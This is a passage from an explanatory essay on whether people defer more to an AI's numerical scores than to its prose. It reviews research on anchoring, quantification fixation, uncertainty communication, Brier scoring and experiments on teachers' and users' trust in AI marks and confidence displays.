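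Röseler and colleagues consider the theory refuted. That may be too strong for marking, because an essay, like a criminal case, offers far more arguments on both sides than a fact such as the length of a river, and someone can recall them selectively. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) found no anchoring when the comparison brought up information that people would have used anyway. By that logic, a number may sway a teacher less if the teacher has already listed the essay's strengths and faults.

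Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that anchors distort the response scale instead. On this view, the teacher reads the essay and forms an opinion as usual, but a 6 seems harsh after a 7.8, so the teacher gives a 6.9 rather than a 6.0. The anchor should not change the teacher's comments or which of two essays the teacher thinks is better. As part of their evidence, Frederick and Mochon reported that they did not find anchoring when the anchor and the answer were in different units.

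Two of Röseler and colleagues' studies fit the scale distortion account, although they had a different purpose. When people answered on a visual scale instead of typing a number, the evidence for anchoring was mixed. When people chose between two options, there was no evidence of anchoring, but that study had just 60 participants. If scale distortion is the main cause, a teacher could avoid much of the problem by comparing essays in pairs.

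An experiment on marking could help settle the matter by collecting comments as well as marks. If a high score led teachers to write more favourable comments, that would support selective recall. If it changed only their marks, adjustment or scale distortion would be more likely.

### Limits to the effect

Anchoring is less dependable when the number has little to do with the question. In a well-known 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that a random number affected how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later tried the same procedure. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes their conclusion that anchoring was very weak for goods and absent for lotteries. Röseler's group also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice can act as anchors.

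A stray number on the page may therefore not affect the teacher's judgment. A model's score is much more likely to do so, since it concerns the same essay, uses the same scale as the teacher's mark and may appear just before the teacher decides.

Warning people about anchoring may not weaken it. A 2022 replication that Röseler and colleagues cite found that neither telling people about anchoring beforehand nor giving them a second mental task changed its strength. If the same is true of marking, a school could not solve the problem by telling teachers to ignore the score.

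### Precise numbers

A score of 7.83 might influence the teacher more than a score of 8. Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy argued in 2008 that people adjust less from a precise number because it makes them think in finer units. Suppose the teacher again considers anything up to 6.8 plausible. Starting from 8 and moving in whole marks, the teacher rejects 7 and settles on 6. Starting from 7.83 and moving a tenth at a time, the teacher stops at about 6.7, a higher mark even though the starting score was slightly lower. This explanation assumes that people adjust in steps, so Röseler and colleagues' results count against it too.

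Precision can also affect what people think of the adviser. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) argued that listeners take a precise figure as a sign of confidence. Schultze and Loschelder (2020) extended the research on precision to advice, using estimates of river lengths. Teigen (2022), in the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that numbers suggest measurement and calculation, and that narrow ranges suggest more knowledge than wide ones. It is often sensible to infer knowledge when a person says "7.83", because people rarely offer two decimals without some basis for them, but software can print two decimals as easily as none.

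Precision can also make people suspicious. Teigen found that people considered a narrow estimate more believable than a wide range that contained it, even though the wide range was more likely to be right. But when he asked another group which estimate they were more sceptical about, they also chose the narrow one. People expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting, and in experiments on weather forecasts they trusted a single predicted value less than a range. Speakers who express great confidence also lose credibility when their listeners can find out how often they were right.

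Under David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten's *congruence principle*, the precision of a statement should match the uncertainty of what it describes. In the earlier example, a model marked the same essay five times and gave scores from 6.4 to 8.9. "Somewhere between 6 and 9" would be a fair summary of those results, but 7.83 would be too precise. The decimal would be easier to justify if the model kept returning 7.8. But if experienced teachers often disagreed by a whole mark about such essays, even a perfectly repeatable 7.8 would be too precise as a statement about quality.

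### What people do when only some qualities have numbers

A number can also affect a choice by making one quality easier to compare than another. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments on this effect, with more than 23,000 participants. In one, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, which had a rating of 5 and cost $400 a night, and Hotel Milton, which had a rating of 3 and cost $100. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and 51.6% of this group chose Hotel Luxe. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and only 33.0% of them chose it.

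The same pattern appeared in quite different decisions. In each row below, one option was better on one quality and worse on another, and only one quality appeared as a number.

| Decision | Option | Chose it when its better quality was a number | Chose it when its worse quality was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Higher rating, higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better management grade, worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
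| Conference venue | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Promotion | More likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Hiring a worker for a real bonus | Better maths score, worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Real donation, in person | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Real donation, US national sample | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

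In some of these experiments, it is hard to argue that the non-numerical information was just vaguer than the numbers. In the conference venue experiment, participants had a key that translated every verbal score into a number, so they knew that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. In the intern experiment, the alternative to a number was a letter grade, which most people understand well.

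The effect could also cost people money. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker answered correctly. Scores on the maths game predicted trivia results better than scores on the angles game. Participants who saw the angles scores as numbers relied on them more and earned an average of 26 cents, compared with 28 cents in the other group.

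Chang and colleagues explain the effect by *comparison fluency*, the ease with which people can see which of two values is larger and by how much. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefits and one with greater efficiency. When the numerical scores were written as 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the plan with greater benefits if benefits were given as numbers, and 75.0% did if efficiency was. When the same values were written as 51/68 and 23/92, those shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of numbers disappeared and, if anything, reversed. Numbers therefore had an advantage only when they were easy to use. Marks out of ten are among the easiest, and most people have known them since school.

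People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible. In the national sample of 602 Americans, the researchers measured this comfort by asking, for example, how good people thought they were at working out a tip. For someone with average comfort, changing which quality was shown as a number shifted the chance of choosing a given charity by about 30 percentage points. Each additional point on the six-point comfort scale increased that shift by about 10 percentage points. Actual skill with numbers, which the researchers tested separately, made no detectable difference, so being better at arithmetic may not protect a teacher or an employer from the effect.

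The researchers tested whether people take a number as a sign that a quality matters. They described restaurants that differed in cost and travel time, and asked participants which of the two was more important. When cost was given as a number, 72.4% chose cost, compared with 76.4% when travel time was given as a number, so putting a number on cost did not make it seem more important. Precision did not explain the results either, since a price range of $25 to $45 produced the effect just as a single price of $35 did. People remembered numerical values slightly better, but this did not account for their choices. The researchers did not test whether people find numbers more trustworthy, but they recommend that others do so.

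Quantification fixation is a bias toward whichever quality is given as a number. In the promotion experiment, some participants saw both qualities as numbers and others saw both in words. In the first group, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias appeared only when one quality was shown as a number and the other in words.

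AI assessments often mix formats in this way. Suppose a model gives the bus essay 7.8 but comments that its evidence is thin, and gives another essay 7.4 but praises its evidence. A teacher choosing one of them for a prize can see at once that 7.8 is higher, but has to think about how much the evidence should count. The experiments suggest that the teacher will favor the essay with the 7.8. They do not show that an entirely numerical assessment is more persuasive than the same assessment in prose. Participants had to choose between two options, so their choices show how they weighed one quality against another, but not how much they relied on the information overall.

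### Trust in numbers and in words

Research on official statistics has measured trust directly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing a statistic, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

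On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. Only the drop for the warning was statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively. In a second experiment, the verbal warning again reduced trust in the number, but not in its source.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A verbal warning without a range reduced trust in both.

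The numerical range was more informative than the verbal warning because it put limits on how wrong the estimate might be. Readers therefore had good reason to prefer it, even if they do not trust numbers more than words in general. All the participants also saw a numerical estimate, so neither study compared a number with a judgment written entirely in prose.

More worryingly, people seemed to pay little attention to how wide the range was. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, which made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Most participants probably didn't know what counted as a wide range for unemployment statistics. Someone who sees a mark of "7.8, plus or minus 0.2" may likewise react much as they would to "7.8, plus or minus 1", unless they know how far apart the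 marks in that class usually are.

Words can steer people more than numbers do. Teigen describes an experiment in which he and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a patient should try a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it when the description gave it "some possibility" of helping, but only a third did when the description said it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only a numerical probability, 58% recommended the treatment. "Some possibility" draws attention to success and "quite uncertain" to failure, and readers apparently took the choice of phrase as advice.

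A written judgment of the bus essay could have a similar effect. "The essay makes a promising case from limited evidence" and "the essay lacks the evidence to support its case" might describe the same fault but lead to different marks. A number could reduce the influence of wording here, although the number would itself be an anchor.

### Anchoring without trust

Anchoring does not require people to trust the number. The participants who watched the wheel of fortune had no reason to believe the number it landed on, and the legal professionals who threw dice knew that their number came from the dice. Authority, by contrast, depends on what people believe about the source. The teacher's move from 6.0 to 6.9 could reflect confidence in the model, or the teacher might have moved just as far after drawing 7.8 at random.

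An experiment could separate these possibilities with three groups of teachers. Suppose those who see no score give the essay an average of 6.0, those who draw 7.8 from a hat give it 6.5, and those who see 7.8 from the model give it 6.9. Anchoring would then explain about 0.5 of the increase, and the teachers' beliefs about the model about 0.4. The split is approximate, since people may process a random number and a piece of advice differently. Without the hat group, the whole 0.9 increase would look like trust in the model.

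Comparisons between a model's scores and its prose have the same problem. Written comments contain no mark to act as an anchor. Teachers who see the 7.8 could therefore give marks closer to it than teachers who read the comments, even if both groups trusted the model equally.

Seeing the model's record of mistakes could help a teacher who trusts it too much. But it might do little against anchoring, since the dice roll influenced the legal professionals even though they knew the number was random.

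## The case for numbers: they can be checked and prose often cannot

Defenders of numbers argue that a figure lets others find out how often its author is wrong, even if it also anchors people and often looks more objective than it is. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared predictions by professionals and by simple formulas with actual outcomes, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate as the professionals.

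### Formulas against professionals

Suppose a university wants to predict how well an applicant will do from test scores, grades and references. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining such information. In *clinical* prediction, people think the case over, perhaps with colleagues. In *mechanical* or statistical prediction, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the answer.

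Paul Meehl reviewed early comparisons of clinical judgment and statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that by 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which clinical judgment had done better, and that another psychologist soon disputed that one.

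*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to a summary quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies, so neither method was clearly ahead in roughly half. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also reports only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

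The formulas can be crude. At the University of Oregon, staff rated 111 psychology graduate students some time after admission. A formula using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 with those ratings when Dawes tested it on students whose results had not been used to set its weights. When he weighted the three measures equally, the correlation rose to 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

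None of these correlations is high. When a dean heard that the formula's correlation was about 0.4 and the committee's about 0.2, he replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable.

His explanation is that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did.

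People are also inconsistent. Researchers have built formulas that imitate a particular judge by estimating how much weight the judge gives each piece of information. These formulas usually predict better than the judge does, perhaps because mood and distraction don't affect them. In one study, 80 graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas imitating them reached 0.50. Formulas with random weights, all pointing in a sensible direction, reached 0.51, so the judges' particular weights seem to have added nothing.

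Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for the formulas that imitated them. A later analysis that rescaled the financial data reversed the result, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

### What "likely" leaves open

These contests were possible because both sides gave predictions that researchers could compare with results. Predictions in prose often can't be checked this way. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who served on the board that had approved the wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official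 had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

No attack came, which favours the member who had estimated a 20% chance over the one who had estimated 80%. But both had agreed to the same sentence, so nobody can say whether it was a good forecast.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the 1961 plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The Chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement.

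People agree much more on the meaning of some phrases than others. In a survey table in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, the most common reading of "likely" among analysts was 70%, and 83% of them agreed to within ten points. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers agreed that closely. Official glossaries don't fully solve this because they differ. In three that Teigen compares, "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO. People may also choose weaker words out of tact, as when a doctor says that a tumour is "possibly" malignant while thinking that it probably is.

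Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what probability each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but generally gave them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher value than people did, so when a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may think them rarer than the probability the model gives that word.

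Petridis and his co-authors also gave each model a number, asked it for a matching phrase, and later asked it what number that phrase meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than they would have done by answering 50 every time.

A model may not use a phrase the way it defines it. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answers in which GPT-4o had expressed its uncertainty in words and gave each phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. On a set of science questions, "very likely" came out at 36%, though people take it to mean about 85%. "I think" came out at 71%, and "likely" came out at zero, though people take "likely" to mean about 66%. A value of exactly zero probably reflects a small number of answers,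 and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a reader who took these phrases in their ordinary sense would have trusted the wrong answers.

### Scoring a forecast

With numbers, people can measure forecasting accuracy directly. The usual tool is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

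Suppose five cities are about to make their buses free, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the chance that each city's car traffic will fall within a year.

| City | Did traffic fall? | Ana | Ana's squared error | Ben | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| C | No | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
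| E | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Brier score | | | **0.124** | | **0.166** |

Ben was closer in four of the five cities but has the worse score, because he was nearly certain about city D and was wrong. If traffic had fallen there, he would have beaten Ana, with a score of 0.006 to Ana's 0.084. So five events are far too few to show who forecasts better, and serious comparisons use hundreds.

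The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting exactly what they believe. If Ana believes the chance is p but reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70% and says so, she expects a score of 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects 0.25.

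Now suppose Ana had written "quite likely" for city D instead of 0.6. Her forecast can't be scored until someone turns that phrase into a number. If a reader decides it means 60%, her score is still 0.124 and she beats Ben. If it means 90%, her score is 0.214 and she loses. The result switches at about 75%, well within the range of ordinary readings, so the winner depends on which number the reader chooses.

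Checking hedged prose can take a lot of work, because the hedges first have to be turned into numbers. Before Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) could test whether models' hedges matched their accuracy in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, they had to pay people to put numbers on 10,000 hedged sentences, with five ratings for each. They discarded ratings that fell far from the average for the level of confidence a sentence was meant to express, and only 1,622 sentences kept three or more ratings. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, so the true disagreement is smaller than this suggests.

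### How much accuracy words throw away

Critics of numerical forecasts often say that the difference between 60% and 70% is just gut feeling. Friedman and his co-authors tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, who had answered 380 questions about world politics in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They divided the probability scale into bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Using two bands corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is probably true, using three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and using seven corresponds to the official lists of phrases.

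| Forecasters | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their original errors were so small. Someone who says 98% for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0004. With three bands, rounding changes the 98% to 83.3% and raises the error to 0.028, about seventy times as much. But they also lost accuracy in the middle of the scale, where rounding their forecasts between 57% and 71% to a single value made those forecasts 7% worse. One of the researchers, Barbara Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about "false precision" can be justified, but that coarse categories discard the beliefs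 of the most accurate forecasters.

The case for fine distinctions is weaker for ordinary forecasters. They would have lost almost no accuracy by using seven well-chosen phrases instead of numbers, and rounding their most extreme forecasts slightly improved the typical result. Even the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish only about eleven levels of probability. A mark out of ten with one decimal has 101 possible values, and these results give no reason to think that any person or model can use them all. Kent came to a similar view through experience. He first tried to define eleven grades of likelihood, but decided that the evidence could not support such sharp distinctions and settled on five.

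Another limit of the study is that nobody in it forecast in words. The researchers had to simulate words by rounding numbers, since they could not score "high confidence" without knowing whether the forecaster meant 70% or 90%. People who write in words might also add detail that rounding cannot capture.

### Bringing disagreement into the open

Numbers also let people see *noise*, the unwanted scatter in different people's judgments of the same case. The estimates of Kent's board members spanned 60 percentage points, and the board did not know it until he asked each member for odds. Two teachers might agree that the bus essay is "clear but thin on evidence" when one would give it 5 and the other 8. Once they write down the marks, they can see that they disagree about how much evidence matters, and the school can address it.

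Numerical scores helped to settle a dispute in Denver in 1974 by separating disagreement about values from disagreement about facts. The police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, civil liberties groups objected, and each side found ballistics experts to support it. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They wanted it to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those three points, without being asked which one the city should buy. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the current one and was less likely to injure them, and everyone accepted it.

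Scores can reveal a language model's inconsistency in the same way. If a teacher asks for five reviews of the bus essay, the comments may all sound alike while the marks differ widely. But the teacher has to ask repeatedly to see this, because a single mark hides the variation as much as a written comment does. A single agreed figure from Kent's board would likewise have hidden the range from 20% to 80%.

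### When a model's number qualifies

A sceptic can accept all these results and still not defer to the score of 7.8. People trust the formulas because researchers compared their predictions with actual grades, diagnoses and bankruptcies. They trust the forecasters because their forecasts were tested on questions worded precisely enough for a judge to record the answer later. The doctors' severity ratings were also numbers but predicted nothing, so putting a judgment in numbers is not enough to make it trustworthy.

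A language model's replies to the same essay can vary, so it lacks the consistency that gave even crude formulas an advantage. This is true even though it could be considered a mechanical procedure, since it runs on a computer, doesn't favour particular students and never gets tired. Perfect consistency would still not show that its marks predicted anything.

Dawes offers a better answer. He thought formulas could be useful even when nobody can measure the outcome. For example, a graduate school might care about applicants' fulfilment over a whole career, which it cannot observe for decades. Dawes suggested giving equal weight to the qualities that probably contribute to it and adding them up, because equal weights had worked well wherever researchers could test them. This gives some support to a rubric total, but little to a single overall mark, which resembles the doctors' severity rating.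 His method also assumes that the scores being added are sound. Dawes used things like test scores and grades, whereas the scores in a model's rubric are usually more of the model's own judgments.

A model's number therefore deserves this kind of deference if it refers to something people can later observe, and if someone has compared enough earlier numbers, produced the same way, with the results. Probabilities of future events can meet both conditions, as can confidence figures on questions with known answers if someone has checked their calibration. Some scores meet them only for a narrow purpose. AIPR's totals qualify for flagging weak papers, and CoGrader's marks for predicting official marks, but not for judging writing in general.

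A mark that a chatbot gives once in a private conversation does not meet the condition. A rating of a pupil's soft skills that nobody compares with later behaviour also fails, as does a percentage attached to a question that nobody will settle. A hiring score fails if the employer never checks how the people it hired turned out, and even an employer who does check will learn nothing about the applicants it rejected. Any of these numbers could meet the condition later if someone tested it.

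Until then, prose can be easier to check than a number, which defenders of numbers tend to overlook. The teacher can reread the bus essay and check in a minute whether its evidence comes from a single city. To check the 7.8, the teacher would need many other essays with trusted marks.

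## Do people defer more to an AI's numbers than to its words?

An AI's mark of 7.8 might sway a teacher because a machine produced it or because it is a number. A *source effect* is the influence of who gives the advice, and a *format effect* is the influence of whether the advice comes as a number or in words. An experimenter can measure a source effect by showing every teacher the same 7.8 and telling half that it came from the AI and half that it came from a colleague. The experimenter can measure a format effect by attributing all the advice to the AI, but giving half the teachers the mark and the other half the two sentences about the bus essay. Critics who suspect that people trust AI scores too much often have both effects in mind, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

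Research on source effects has produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*: people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people overall (as explained in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). In 2019 other researchers reported *algorithm appreciation* in a paper subtitled "People prefer algorithmic to human judgment" (cited in *More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). Both can be true, because people may trust an algorithm at first and stop trusting it when they see it fail.

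### A wrong mark from a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the source effect on marking by asking 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Each teacher saw a student's work with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and it deserved a 2. The researchers attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system, and measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the correct one.

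| Mark shown | Correct mark | Average error when a colleague gave the 5 | Average error when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and his co-authors estimate that the AI label increased the average error in the harsh version by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and experience. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. In the lenient version the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mistake was harsh or lenient.

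Both groups saw the same number, so the experiment tests the effect of the mark's source but not its format. The teachers might have deferred just as much to an AI that called the work "mediocre". No group marked the work without seeing a 5, so the experiment also cannot show how much the number itself influenced the teachers' marks. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.38 points off, even though the list made the correct mark easy to work out. Anchoring could explain part of that error, but so could reluctance to overrule a colleague. The errors were larger in the lenient version, whoever was said to have given the mark, perhaps because few teachers like to give a student 2 out of 10.

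The teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, and on average they were slightly unwilling to allow AI marking in general (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). Yet they deferred to the AI more, leaving more of its harsh mistake in place. Megalokonomou explains this in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence."

The data support this explanation only weakly. The paper reports that teachers thought the AI less able than the colleague in both versions, but its analysis of the harsh version describes the AI label as raising perceived ability, and it does not reconcile the two statements. The teachers also rated the grader's ability after choosing a mark, so those who had just let a low mark stand might have given a higher rating to justify their decision.

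In the harsh version, the label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but no detectable effect on teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree or felt less at ease with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain. Humanities teachers showed the largest effect, at 0.53 points. They are the most likely to mark work like the bus essay, which has no list of right answers to check against. Without such a list, teachers might rely more on the AI, or they might trust their own reading more.

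### Percentages compared with labels and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, did vary the format, although their numbers were confidence figures rather than ratings. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. One group saw a percentage under the answer, either 85% or 30%. Other groups saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, icons of sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. The last group saw only the answer.

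Participants then rated how much they would trust the chatbot, from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest with percentages and highest with labels, followed closely by source icons. The differences were small, at 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the label group would be more trusting than a random person from the percentage group only about 54% of the time. Trust was not significantly lower with percentages than with nothing shown. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the format had no detectable effect on trust, but trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher after right answers than after wrong ones.

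This is evidence against the idea that any percentage makes an AI look authoritative. But 30% confidence means that the answer is probably wrong, so lower trust could mean that people understood the figure. "Low confidence" is vaguer, and the source icons did not indicate any doubt. If people had found 30% much more alarming than "low confidence", however, the gap between high and low confidence should have been widest for percentages. Warren and colleagues found no sign of this when they asked how accurate the answer seemed. Across all the formats, high confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, so participants made little use of the confidence information in any format.

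Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, and most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. One said of a medical question, "I would feel more safe and trusting if it said the percent." But they interpreted the percentage differently. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer. Someone who interprets 85% as a sign that the answer has been checked has less reason to look for mistakes than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

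### Figures compared with explanations

In *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key*, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) gave 441 non-experts advice from a classification algorithm. The advice came with a numerical explanation (such as a figure for the algorithm's certainty), a verbal explanation (like those a language model writes), or both. Numerical explanations helped people notice uncertainty and errors, but people relied on the advice far less than the stated certainty would suggest. Verbal explanations led to more reliance and a greater risk of accepting wrong advice. People relied on the AI even more, and more blindly, when they saw both.

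This result suggests that people defer more to words, but the two kinds of explanation served different purposes. People can use a certainty figure to judge how likely the advice is to be wrong, whereas a verbal explanation usually gives them reasons to accept it. A verbal explanation that focused on reasons for doubt might have reduced reliance. The effect of combining numbers and words matters in practice because tools such as AIPR attach a score to a written review. If ratings work like certainty figures, the combination could be more persuasive than either alone.

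In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither. The three groups felt equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI to about the same extent. Participants were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

### When a number settles what a word means

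Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, compared numbers with words while holding their meaning nearly constant, in an experiment that did not involve AI. They gave 200 people in the UK a series of lottery tickets, each of which could win £2. Fifty-one people saw the chance of winning as a percentage, such as 75%. The other 149 saw a phrase that the UN's climate panel uses for that level of probability, such as "likely".

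Each participant named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer then generated a random offer between £0 and £2, and the participant sold the ticket for that amount if it was higher than their price. This procedure gives people no reason to exaggerate. Someone who values a ticket at £1.40 but asks for £1.60 doesn't get a better price, and loses the sale if the offer falls between the two.

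A ticket with a 75% chance of winning £2 is worth £1.50 on average. People who saw "75%" asked for £1.54, and people who saw "likely" asked for £1.40. Some of the second group may have thought "likely" meant less than 75%, so Bodenberger and Thommes repeated the comparison using only those who took it to mean 75% to 80%. After they adjusted for age and other differences, the gap was 23 pence. It was 14 pence for "about as likely as not" compared with 50%, and they found no reliable difference at 1%, 25% or 99%.

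The researchers attribute the gap to *ambiguity aversion*, the tendency to avoid bets whose odds are unknown. A participant may correctly guess that "likely" means 75% but still can't be sure. For the same reason, a teacher might act more readily on "a 75% chance of passing" than on "likely to pass", even if both suggest the same odds. The study is the clearest evidence in this section that a number can have more influence than equivalent words. However, only 51 people saw the numbers, which were the stated odds of a lottery. A chatbot's 75% may have no such basis, so a reader who treats it like lottery odds may give it too much authority.

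### The authority of prose

People can also defer heavily to AI systems that don't use numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Some worked without AI. The rest saw written answers from a fictional AI search engine, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

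| What participants saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 77.6% | 67.9% |

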